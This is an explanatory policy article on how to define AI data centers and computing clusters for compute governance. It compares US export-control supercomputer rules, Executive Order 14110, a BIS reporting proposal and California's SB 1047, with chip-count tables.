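# How to Define an AI Data Center for Compute Governance

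## Why does compute governance need a definition of an AI data center?

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on the hardware that runs it. "Compute" is short for computing power, and in AI most of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators. These are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which house computing equipment and supply its power, cooling and network connections. A rule for AI data centers has to state which facilities it covers, because many data centers contain no AI chips, others hold some alongside ordinary business servers, and the largest AI systems fill whole campuses.

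### From chip to campus

A server, the smallest machine that works by itself, usually holds four to eight AI chips. Servers sit in a rack, a cabinet that gives them power and a network switch. A current AI rack draws about 120 kilowatts and performs about 5 × 10^17 operations per second, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). A fast network joins many racks into a computing cluster, which can work on one job. A building may hold one or more clusters, and a campus is a group of neighboring buildings. Eight thousand 120-kilowatt racks would draw just under a gigawatt, about as much as the computing equipment at the largest AI sites drew in late 2026.

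A data center includes the building, power supply and cooling, while a cluster is only the machines and the network between them, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) makes this distinction and notes that one data center may host several clusters. It quotes a definition of a data center from the international standard ISO/IEC 22237-1, which covers structures for information technology in general and does not mention AI. A cluster can also be larger than a data center. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.

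Whether a limit applies per data center or per cluster changes who falls under a rule. Suppose a campus holds three unconnected clusters, each at 40 percent of a legal limit. Under a per-data-center limit, the campus is over at 120 percent, but under a per-cluster limit, none of the clusters is over.

### The quantities involved

Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Inference is the computation that runs a model to produce outputs. One copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips for inference, but a popular service runs a great many copies.

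The operations in these counts are FLOP, single arithmetic steps on non-integer numbers. FLOP measures total work, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. A chip's speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits it uses for each number. An H100 reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and about 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. A limit in FLOP/s that doesn't specify the precision is therefore ambiguous, because the same chip could be rated at either speed.

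Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results over the interconnect, the network links between chips or machines. Engineers rate the speed of these links in bits per second. In modeling that van Berkel cites, this communication took 20 to 50 percent of the training time of GPT-3, a 2020 model, depending on the chip generation.

Theoretical peak is the speed a system would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak of Colossus, xAI's system in Memphis, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, which is the 16-bit speed of one chip multiplied by 200,000 chips. Utilization is the share of peak that real work achieves, and van Berkel gives 40 to 70 percent for training the most advanced models. At peak, Colossus could repeat the GPT-4 training computation in about 28 hours, but at 40 percent utilization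 it would take nearly three days. Regulators and researchers still mostly count peak, because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet and a chip count.

### The duties that depend on the definition

Laws and proposals attach at least seven kinds of duty to large computing facilities or the companies behind them.

- Reporting. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts. A later order revoked it in January 2025.
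- Licensing. An operator or its customer needs permission for certain work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, could refuse to run a model without a required license.
- Security standards. The same authors want providers to protect models and data against theft, both on site and online.
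- Customer checks. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige a provider to verify who is renting its machines. The 2023 order planned such checks for foreign customers.
- Inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
- Export permission. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, and a definition can decide whether a whole computing system needs permission too.
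- Construction limits. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues for governing the growth of data center infrastructure itself, on environmental grounds.

A definition that suits one of these duties can be useless for another. A construction limit is a response to the use of electricity, water and land, and a building full of storage servers uses all three. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) describes European Union rules that already require environmental assessments before construction for data centers in general, whether or not the site will do AI work. A duty to report training capacity concerns the chips and their interconnect, so a 100-megawatt site of web servers is irrelevant to it.

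Customer checks and inspections also need different definitions. A provider checks its customers wherever its machines are, so Heim and colleagues define their subject as the legal entity that owns and operates data centers, and treat the physical site as secondary. An inspector needs an address and a boundary. If one customer rents 500 chips in each of ten buildings, the provider should see a single customer with 5,000 chips, but under a rule for inspecting buildings, all ten sites may be too small to visit.

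### Five choices in every definition

Whoever drafts a definition must decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, which machines to count together, whether their purpose matters, and who is responsible for complying.

A definition could be based on the number of chips, their speed, the electrical power or the network bandwidth, and these measures rank sites differently. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, lists Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in the world by the power of its computing equipment, at 1,037 megawatts. But the site ranks third in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 818,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws 946 megawatts.

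Compute can be governed at any level from the single chip to the company that owns a hundred sites. For international agreements, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers. They write that fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chip production, and that chips are closer to the activity a treaty would regulate. They still want both kinds of monitoring, and they think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic rules, which people would try less hard to evade. Under their proposal, inspectors would still have to go to data centers to count the chips, so they would need to know which buildings to visit.

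The aggregation rule determines what to add up before applying the threshold. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometers apart, as one AI data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. Pilz and colleagues count a system as one supercomputer if it is on one contiguous campus and can support training large models. Two AI buildings six kilometers apart with the same owner and no network link would therefore be one data center under Epoch AI's approach, but not one supercomputer under Pilz and colleagues'.

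Defining an AI data center by its purpose is difficult because the same chips can often train a model one week and serve it the next. A definition can be based on what the machines can do, as Pilz and colleagues' is, or on how they are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on monitoring to confirm that large data centers do only non-AI work or permitted AI work. It also calls for countries to stop housing AI chips with unrelated computing equipment, so that monitors have less to sort through. According to the commentary, however, separating the equipment could be more trouble than monitoring mixed sites.

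Regulators must also decide who has to comply, because the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company whose models run on them may be three different firms. Outsiders often do not know who the last one is. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Veld and Baker, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that duties on operators could give the US government influence over chips already installed in other countries. Export controls, by contrast, act mainly on new sales.

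### Two ways to get it wrong

A definition can cover facilities that pose no concern or miss ones that do. Scher and Thiergart consider a rule requiring countries to declare every data center above about 5 megawatts. It would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks, and most of them would have no AI chips. They cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center electricity use, though AI has grown a great deal since, so the share will have changed. Under such a broad rule, inspectors would spend time at sites that pose no concern, operators would pay for compliance, and customers with nothing to do with AI would lose some confidentiality.

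Raising the threshold to 100 megawatts would exempt most of those sites, but it could also exempt large training runs spread across several sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters contain 100,000 chips, and if their owner can make them train one model together, every site in a large training run could be far below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become workable, and they think even a 30 percent cost penalty would not deter a state intent on breaking an agreement. They base this forecast on what they call a cursory understanding of the research. If they are right, the threshold would miss the developers who split up their machines to avoid it, which is worse than missing developers at random.

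How much each error matters depends on what the law requires. Making a university file an unnecessary one-page report is a nuisance, but making it get an unnecessary license could delay its research for months. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for reporting than for licensing, even if both laws use the words "AI data center."

### The case for governing facilities, and the doubts

One reason to regulate facilities is that the rest of AI is hard to regulate. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can count them and cut off a user. Sastry and colleagues base their case on this difference. Frontier training also requires a huge number of chips, and van Berkel describes hundreds of thousands working on one model.

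Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites, and its *Methodology* estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. A regulator who dealt with only about a hundred sites would therefore reach roughly half of the total. The rest is at sites that Epoch AI has not covered, and it warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount.

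Large sites are also usually easy to see. Analysts at Epoch AI recognize them on satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, and local permits often supply the details. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception because they show no obvious cooling fans from above, yet they can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing, so a regulator needs records from the operator or access to the site to find out.

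Privacy is the most immediate objection. Records of who computes what can expose trade secrets and personal matters, and a government file on the location and capacity of major data centers would interest spies. Heim and colleagues reply that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from other work without reading a customer's code, by using billing data and basic technical measurements they already have. They admit that these methods still need to be made more robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

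*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds cost the industry as a whole little, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about tenfold in two years. A fixed threshold that covers only the largest sites today could soon cover ordinary commercial ones.

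Rules on facilities can't reach AI systems that take little compute to train or modify. AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding model, took less than 10^23 operations to train, and researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Sastry and colleagues, who report both cases, conclude that such systems need other kinds of regulation. They would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from compute governance, which would also protect most people's privacy. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced in 2022.

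A narrow definition does much less to address the concentration of power, because it would still give officials a say over the machines that matter most, and large companies would have a strong incentive to influence those officials. Sastry and colleagues suggest legal safeguards against this danger, such as court review, public reports and limits on what a regulator may demand.

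## How do US export controls define a supercomputer, and would that definition work for AI?

The Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales of US technology abroad, have defined "supercomputer" since October 2022, and anyone drafting a rule for AI data centers could borrow that definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes the regulations and uses the term to decide when a supplier needs a license for equipment bound for China and some other countries.

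### The definition and its notes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* (section 772.1 of the regulations) defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity (theoretical peak) of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or at least 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s. The wording in force in August 2026 matches what the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) first published.

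The first of two notes to the definition explains the volume, which the regulations call an envelope. A rack that takes up 4 by 4 feet of floor and stands 6.5 feet high fills 104 cubic feet, so the envelope holds 400 racks on 6,400 square feet of floor, an area about a third larger than a basketball court. The envelope may include empty floor between the racks and extend to adjacent floors of a building. Note 2 describes a typical supercomputer as a system of many racks with thousands of "closely coupled" cores, the parts of a processor that carry out calculations. The cores work in parallel over a network, and the system draws enough power to need cooling.

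One commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what "closely coupled" meant and whether the type of interconnect mattered. BIS (2023) replied that closely coupled cores work in parallel in the same location, over a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, two common kinds of network. Computers joined over long distances through the internet fall outside the definition. BIS also said that Note 2 is a general description and adds no requirements to the main definition.

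If Note 2 has no legal force, the exclusion of long-distance systems must come from somewhere else, most likely the envelope, since machines in two cities can't fit within the same 41,600 cubic feet. But the envelope also excludes two halls half a mile apart, no matter how well they work together over a fast private fiber link.

Measuring computers by their 64-bit speed comes from scientific computing. A simulation of an explosion or of airflow repeats its calculations so many times that rounding errors build up unless each number has many digits. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes how US officials replaced an earlier measure of computer speed. They considered counting processors, or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but these options raised problems of definition or required more confidential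 data from vendors. The officials concluded that 64-bit arithmetic was the most meaningful measure. When BIS introduced the supercomputer definition in 2022, it gave nuclear weapons design and hypersonic missiles as reasons, along with AI.

### What section 744.23 does with the term

The definition takes effect mainly through section 744.23, an end-use control, which restricts goods according to how the buyer will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a supplier to get a license before sending certain chips, computers and components abroad if it knows that they will help to develop, build, install, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The supplier also needs a license if it knows that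 the items will become part of a component of such a machine. No license exceptions apply, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications. It presumes approval for end users with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a company from Macau or an embargoed country owns a majority of them.

The most powerful AI chips already need a license for export to China because of their own speed. Section 744.23 adds less advanced goods, including some ordinary commercial products. A separate 2022 provision extends the control to many foreign-made items if they, or the plants that make them, depend on certain US technology or software.

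A commenter complained that the supercomputer threshold was easy to reach and that the rule could block the sale of a standard laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. BIS answered that the definition contains clear technical parameters and left them unchanged. Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese computer could be below the threshold when a supplier makes a sale and later pass it with parts from other suppliers. BIS said suppliers in that situation should examine the information they receive in the normal course of business but don't need to collect a statement from every computer user in China. It also promised to add more supercomputer operators to its Entity List, a public list of organizations that need special licenses.

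BIS can tolerate an imprecise definition because it can tell a supplier directly that a particular sale needs a license, and it can publish the names of organizations it is concerned about. In 2022, BIS expected section 744.23 to produce five additional license applications a year, compared with 1,600 from its new controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Ambiguity would matter much more in a domestic reporting or licensing rule, because each data center operator would have to work out for itself whether it was covered.

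### How many AI chips make a supercomputer

The table uses the peak speeds in Nvidia's data sheets for the versions of its chips sold in eight-chip servers. A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop. The 64-bit and 32-bit speeds determine whether a system counts as a supercomputer, while the 16-bit speed matters for AI training.

| Chip | 64-bit peak (teraflops) | Chips for 100 petaflops at 64 bits | 32-bit peak (teraflops) | Chips for 200 petaflops at 32 bits | 16-bit peak (teraflops) |
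|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 5,129 | 19.5 | 10,257 | 312 |
| H100 | 67 | 1,493 | 67 | 2,986 | 990 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,703 | 75 | 2,667 | 2,250 |
| B300 | about 1.25 | 80,000 | 75 | 2,667 | 2,250 |

A system counts as a supercomputer when it reaches either limit, which takes 1,493 H100s or 2,667 B200s. A definition for AI should require fewer B200s than H100s, because the B200 is more than twice as fast at 16 bits. The smallest H100 system that qualifies reaches about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the smallest B200 system reaches 6 × 10^18. An owner who bought B200s instead of H100s could therefore have four times the AI capacity before the definition applied.

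The problem is clearer with the B300. Nvidia designed it for AI and cut its 64-bit speed by about 97 percent from the B200's level, while leaving 16-bit speed unchanged. At 4 bits, which some AI work now uses, the chip reaches roughly 14,000 teraflops, about 11,000 times its 64-bit speed. On the A100, 16-bit arithmetic was only 16 times faster than 64-bit.

If the definition had only the 64-bit limit, an owner could install nearly 80,000 B300s without meeting the definition of a supercomputer. Those chips would reach 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, close to the peak of the whole Colossus system in March 2025. The 32-bit limit prevents this because 2,667 B300s are enough to reach it. But chipmakers might not keep 32-bit speed high. If Nvidia cut it by the same proportion as it cut 64-bit speed in the B300, reaching the limit would take about 79,000 chips.

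The decline in 64-bit speed may not continue steadily. For Rubin, the generation after the B300, Nvidia has announced about 33 teraflops at 64 bits, or about 200 when software builds 64-bit results from lower-precision operations. Reaching 100 petaflops would take about 3,000 Rubin chips without this method and 500 with it. The method does not appear in the definition or its notes.

It is also unclear what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips have a format called TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. A B300 performs about 1,100 teraflops in this format. If TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic, about 180 B300s make a supercomputer. Otherwise, it takes 2,667. The regulations refer to a formula in a technical note for an older measure of 64-bit speed, but the supercomputer definition has no formula.

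Some AI chips have no published 64-bit or 32-bit speed. Google's public specifications for its AI chips, the TPUs, for example, give speeds at 16 and 8 bits. An outsider who knows how many TPUs a building contains can calculate its AI capacity but can't tell whether it is a supercomputer under the export rules.

Measuring high-precision performance also covers machines that regulators might want to leave out of an AI rule. A weather service with 1,500 H100s has a supercomputer under this definition even if it never trains an AI model. This makes sense for weapons-related export controls, because the same hardware can simulate a nuclear explosion. If regulators used the definition to require reports of AI capacity, they would need a separate exemption for the weather service or would have to accept an unnecessary but harmless report from it.

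Adding up the capacity of all the machines, however, suits AI well because a limit on each chip would miss a large cluster of weaker chips. The definition could keep this element and use a numerical precision closer to what AI work needs.

### What fits inside the envelope

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72 chips. With 400 of these racks, the envelope would hold 28,800 chips. At 120 kilowatts per rack, van Berkel's figure for current AI racks, the whole set would draw 48 megawatts. The chips would have a peak performance of 2,160 petaflops at 32 bits, nearly 11 times the limit. A real hall would hold somewhat fewer chips, since network switches and cooling units take up some of the space.

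The numbers are smaller with H100s. Four eight-chip servers in each rack would make 12,800 chips, which would draw 16 megawatts at about 10 kilowatts per server and reach about 860 petaflops at 64 bits. The same number of A100s, arranged the same way, would draw around 10 megawatts and reach 250 petaflops. So the same floor space can now hold equipment with several times the power draw and computing capacity of a few years ago.

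The smallest systems that qualify take up very little of this space. At 72 chips per rack, 38 racks of B300s exceed 200 petaflops and draw about 4.6 megawatts, which is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Colossus 2 draws about as much power as twenty full envelopes. But at 40 percent utilization, a 38-rack system could still repeat the GPT-4 training computation in a little over three months.

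The density limit excludes almost no sizable AI hall. To reach 200 petaflops in 400 rack spaces, each space must average half a petaflop at 32 bits, and a single eight-chip B300 server supplies 0.6 petaflops. An operator with enough chips to reach 200 petaflops would have to spread them out deliberately to avoid the definition.

An operator might be able to avoid the definition by spreading racks out. Thirty-seven racks of B300s come to 199.8 petaflops, just under the limit. If the racks stood about 13 feet apart, each would take up about 173 square feet, and no ordinary block of 6,400 square feet would contain enough of them to qualify. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then need about 240,000 square feet. That is a lot of extra floor space, but the cluster would lose little speed because optical links between racks work over much longer distances than 13 feet.

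Whether spacing out the racks would work legally depends on the shape of the envelope, which the definition doesn't specify. Under Note 1, the envelope "may" include empty floor between racks, which suggests it doesn't have to. A regulator could draw the boundary around the racks and leave out the aisles, in which case spacing would make no difference.

The definition is ambiguous for very large systems. At 72 chips per rack, a cluster of 100,000 B300s fills about 1,390 racks, too many to fit in one envelope. If the entire system has to fit, the definition would exclude the largest AI clusters but cover much smaller ones. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that. The more sensible reading is that a system qualifies if any part of it small enough to fit in the envelope reaches the required speed. A drafter who borrows the definition should state this explicitly.

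Even on the sensible reading, the definition gives no way to determine where a large system ends. One 400-rack section would be enough to make the system a supercomputer, but it is unclear whether the other 990 racks belong to the same supercomputer. This matters little for an export control, because the supplier needs a license either way, but it would affect the number operators had to report if a rule required them to report their total capacity.

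Physical closeness has some value for AI because it makes a fast network between the chips easier to build. But the envelope measures closeness by volume and sets no minimum network speed. BIS named Ethernet as an example of a high-speed interconnect, but practically every data center uses Ethernet, at speeds that vary enormously. Specifying how fast the chips must be able to exchange data would be more direct.

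The envelope also doesn't have to match a building, so one building can contain several supercomputers, as well as machines that aren't part of any. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats each building as a separate "facility" in its guidance on chip factories, but the supercomputer definition doesn't use that word.

### Can a shared cloud hall be one system?

A cloud company may rent the AI chips in one hall to many customers at once. Suppose fifty customers rent 500 B300s each. Together the 25,000 chips have a 32-bit peak of 1,875 petaflops, more than nine times the limit, but each customer's share is only 37.5 petaflops. The hall exceeds the limit if it counts as one computing system, but not if each customer's share counts as a separate system.

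The regulations define a system as any combination of equipment, parts, software and similar items that "operate together to perform a function." A note refers readers to engineering standards from NASA and from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers. The definition applies throughout the export rules and covers far more than computers. It doesn't mention cloud computing.

There is a good argument that the hall is one system. The provider runs all the machines with the same management software, and they perform a common function, supplying computing power to customers. If the machines share a fast network, the provider could rent the entire hall to a single customer next month. The supercomputer definition also refers to maximum theoretical capacity, which doesn't depend on how the machines are currently rented.

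The opposing argument relies on the word "together." Fifty customers run unrelated jobs, and software keeps their data apart. If serving customers counted as a common function, nearly everything in a data center would operate together, including storage and web servers that contribute nothing to a large calculation, so the word "system" would hardly limit the definition.

The opposing argument is stronger for a colocation hall, where each customer installs its own machines and often its own network, and the landlord supplies only space, power and cooling. Nobody can combine the machines to run one job without the owners' agreement and new cabling, so it would be odd to treat them as a single computing system just because they are in the same building.

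The definition probably treats a hall with one operator and one fast network as a single system, but not separately owned clusters with no network between them. This is an inference from the wording, as searches found no guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or legal commentary on the question. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) includes five questions on section 744.23, but all of them are about chip factories and manufacturing equipment.

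BIS has had trouble even with simpler questions about what belongs to a supercomputer. One commenter asked whether data storage in a separate cabinet counted as a component. BIS replied in 2023 that such equipment is neither a computer nor a component of one, but wrote in the next sentence that it is a component for the purposes of the supercomputer control. This reply gives operators little help in deciding where their systems end.

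### Who uses the machines

The supercomputer definition classifies a machine by its speed and size, regardless of who owns or uses it. It also ignores what the machine computes, so the same test covers training and inference. This makes the definition easy to apply, since a supplier can count chips without knowing about the software.

The drawback is that section 744.23 then depends on where the machine is. The supercomputer control does not cover a machine in Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents it. A commenter warned BIS that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, including the United States. In 2023 BIS said that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond.

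The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since given suppliers a list of warning signs. One is a cloud company that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Another is a data center that can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. Neither is a criterion in the definition of a supercomputer.

A larger change took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a new section 744.24 requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to some data centers, wherever they are in the world. The license is required if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters,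 in Macau or an embargoed country. The requirement can also arise after delivery if the data center begins to serve such a customer.

For this control, BIS used a limit of 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, roughly half the number that make a supercomputer. The new rule also has no envelope. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, including digitally connected sites that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole.

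A hall can exceed the new TPP limit without meeting the definition of a supercomputer. Two thousand B200s have a peak of 74 petaflops at 64 bits and 150 at 32 bits, which is too low to count as a supercomputer. But their total TPP is about 72 million, six times the new limit, so a supplier that knew a Chinese company would rent all of them would need a license to ship them.

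## How have AI rules and proposals defined a large computing cluster?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a large AI cluster, for reporting inside the United States, by its AI training speed and the network between its machines. Export officials had earlier defined a supercomputer by its high-precision speed and the space it filled. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the California legislature both wrote modified versions of the order's definition. Researchers have since proposed a limit several thousand times lower for an international treaty.

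### Executive Order 14110

The order, as it appears in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster." Commerce was supposed to write the technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duty covered any cluster that met three conditions:

- The machines are physically co-located in a single data center.
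- Data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s "transitively" connects them.
- Counting operations on integers as well as FLOP, their "theoretical maximum" speed is 10^20 per second "for training AI."

The reports had to disclose each cluster's existence, location, and total computing power. The government would have learned where large-scale training was possible, but not whether anyone was doing it. Developers of large models had to report their training plans separately.

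Requiring co-location gives each cluster an address, so its location can be reported. It also excludes machines in different cities, even if they work together well. The order didn't define "data center," so it is unclear whether a campus of four buildings counted as one data center or four.

The networking condition excludes chips that share a building but can't train a model together efficiently. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected even if the link between them runs through switches or other machines. Without that word, almost no large cluster would meet the condition, because each server isn't cabled directly to thousands of others.

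The order also didn't specify whether 100 Gbit/s was the speed of one link or of all the links on a server. If the condition applies to each link, standard 100 Gbit/s equipment falls just outside it. An owner could then give each server eight such links, for a total of 800 Gbit/s, and not have to report the cluster. H100 servers normally have eight links of 400 Gbit/s, so they meet the condition on either reading.

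"For training AI" is the vaguest phrase in the definition. It could limit the reporting duty to clusters intended for training, or it could specify which kind of computing capacity to count. The second reading fits better because the phrase comes directly after the capacity figure and the order refers to a "potential" large-scale cluster. On that reading, a cluster used only to run chatbots would still be reportable if it had enough capacity for training.

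The order used the same definition for foreign customers of US cloud companies. By default, a cloud company would have to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met all three conditions. A run split between two smaller data centers would not have met this test. American developers could not have avoided reporting this way, because they had to report any model above 10^26 operations regardless of the cluster they used.

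*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed governments can administer reporting based on compute, but the evidence for this is thin. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey only to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large general-purpose models with possible security risks. A company that owned a huge cluster but trained no models of its own might never have received it. President Trump revoked the order a year later, before BIS had a permanent system for cluster reports.

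### What BIS and California changed

BIS proposed that permanent system in September 2024, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). By then California's legislature had passed its own bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Both texts kept the 10^20 figure and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

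| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One data center | No condition | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Precision | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Link to training | Capacity "for training AI" | Capacity "for AI training" | "Can be used for" training |
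| Main duty | Report the cluster | Notify BIS each quarter and answer questions | Check certain customers |
| Outcome | Revoked, January 2025 | No final rule known | Vetoed, September 2024 |

Dropping the co-location requirement matters most for an owner with several sites. Suppose a company has two data centers, each with 60,000 H100s, connected by a fast fiber link. Each site reaches about 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the company would have had nothing to report under the executive order. Together they reach 1.2 × 10^20, which is enough to meet the threshold in the BIS proposal and SB 1047. The company could still argue that a cable between two cities is not "data center networking," a phrase which all three texts use without defining.

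BIS raised the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s without explaining why. If the figure applies to each link, a cluster built with standard equipment would need links of 400 Gbit/s or more. Many servers with A100s, the generation before the H100, use 200 Gbit/s links and would no longer qualify. This would change little in practice, since it takes about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

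The proposal also specified how to count operations. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS would count each such step as two operations, as chipmakers do. Otherwise, an owner could count it as one and halve the cluster's reported speed.

Under the proposal, companies would notify BIS every quarter of any cluster they planned to acquire or develop in the following six months, which would give officials warning before the cluster was running. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The requirement would apply to US companies, their foreign branches, and universities.

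The proposal was loosely drafted in places. The reporting duty applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so it was unclear whether a company had to report one it already owned. The proposal's introduction suggests it did. BIS's list of question topics covered model training, security and test results, but not a cluster's location or size, although the executive order required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was not exhaustive.

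BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, a small burden for companies that can afford such clusters. The proposal cited both the executive order and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry. Revoking the order therefore removed the instruction to collect reports but not, by itself, the legal power to do so.

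California's SB 1047, recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required cluster operators to check any customer using enough computing power to train a model that the bill covered. Such a model generally took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill's definition is the clearest about a cluster's purpose. A cluster counts if it "can be used for training artificial intelligence," regardless of its current use.

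SB 1047 was less flexible than the federal texts. It required a state agency to update the bill's thresholds for models every year from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the 10^20 figure for clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### How many chips is 10^20?

None of the three definitions specifies a numerical precision, so the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on which of a chip's advertised speeds one uses. Nvidia also advertises speeds with sparsity, which assume that two of every four numbers in part of the calculation are zero, so the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Developers rarely train large models this way.

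The table gives the number of H100s or B300s needed to meet each definition. Nvidia began selling the B300 in 2025. Speeds are in teraflops and exclude sparsity unless the row includes it.

| Operations counted | H100 speed | H100s for 10^20 | B300 speed | B300s for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 101,000 | 2,250 | 44,400 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 4,500 | 22,200 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 | 9,000 | 11,100 |
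| 4-bit | Not available | Not available | about 14,000 | about 7,100 |

Whether xAI's Colossus cluster was reportable depended on the numerical precision at which its FLOP/s were counted, which the order and the proposal had left open. Colossus started in September 2024, the month BIS published its proposal, with a reported 100,000 H100s. That is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 1 percent below the limit, and nearly double the limit at 8 bits.

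Both readings are reasonable. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's highest speed in any format, which on a B300 is its 4-bit speed. "For training AI" suggests only the formats that developers train in. In 2023 that mostly meant 16 bits, but practice has changed since then. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model in 8 bits. If the definition follows training practice, it takes fewer chips to reach the limit whenever developers learn to train at a lower precision, even if the law stays the same.

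BIS removed one source of disagreement by excluding sparsity, but left a larger one, the numerical precision used to measure performance. Choosing 8 bits instead of 16 changes the required number of H100s by a factor of two, and choosing 4 bits instead of 16 changes the required number of B300s by a factor of six. With 72 B300s per rack, the limit is between about 100 and 620 racks, depending on the precision.

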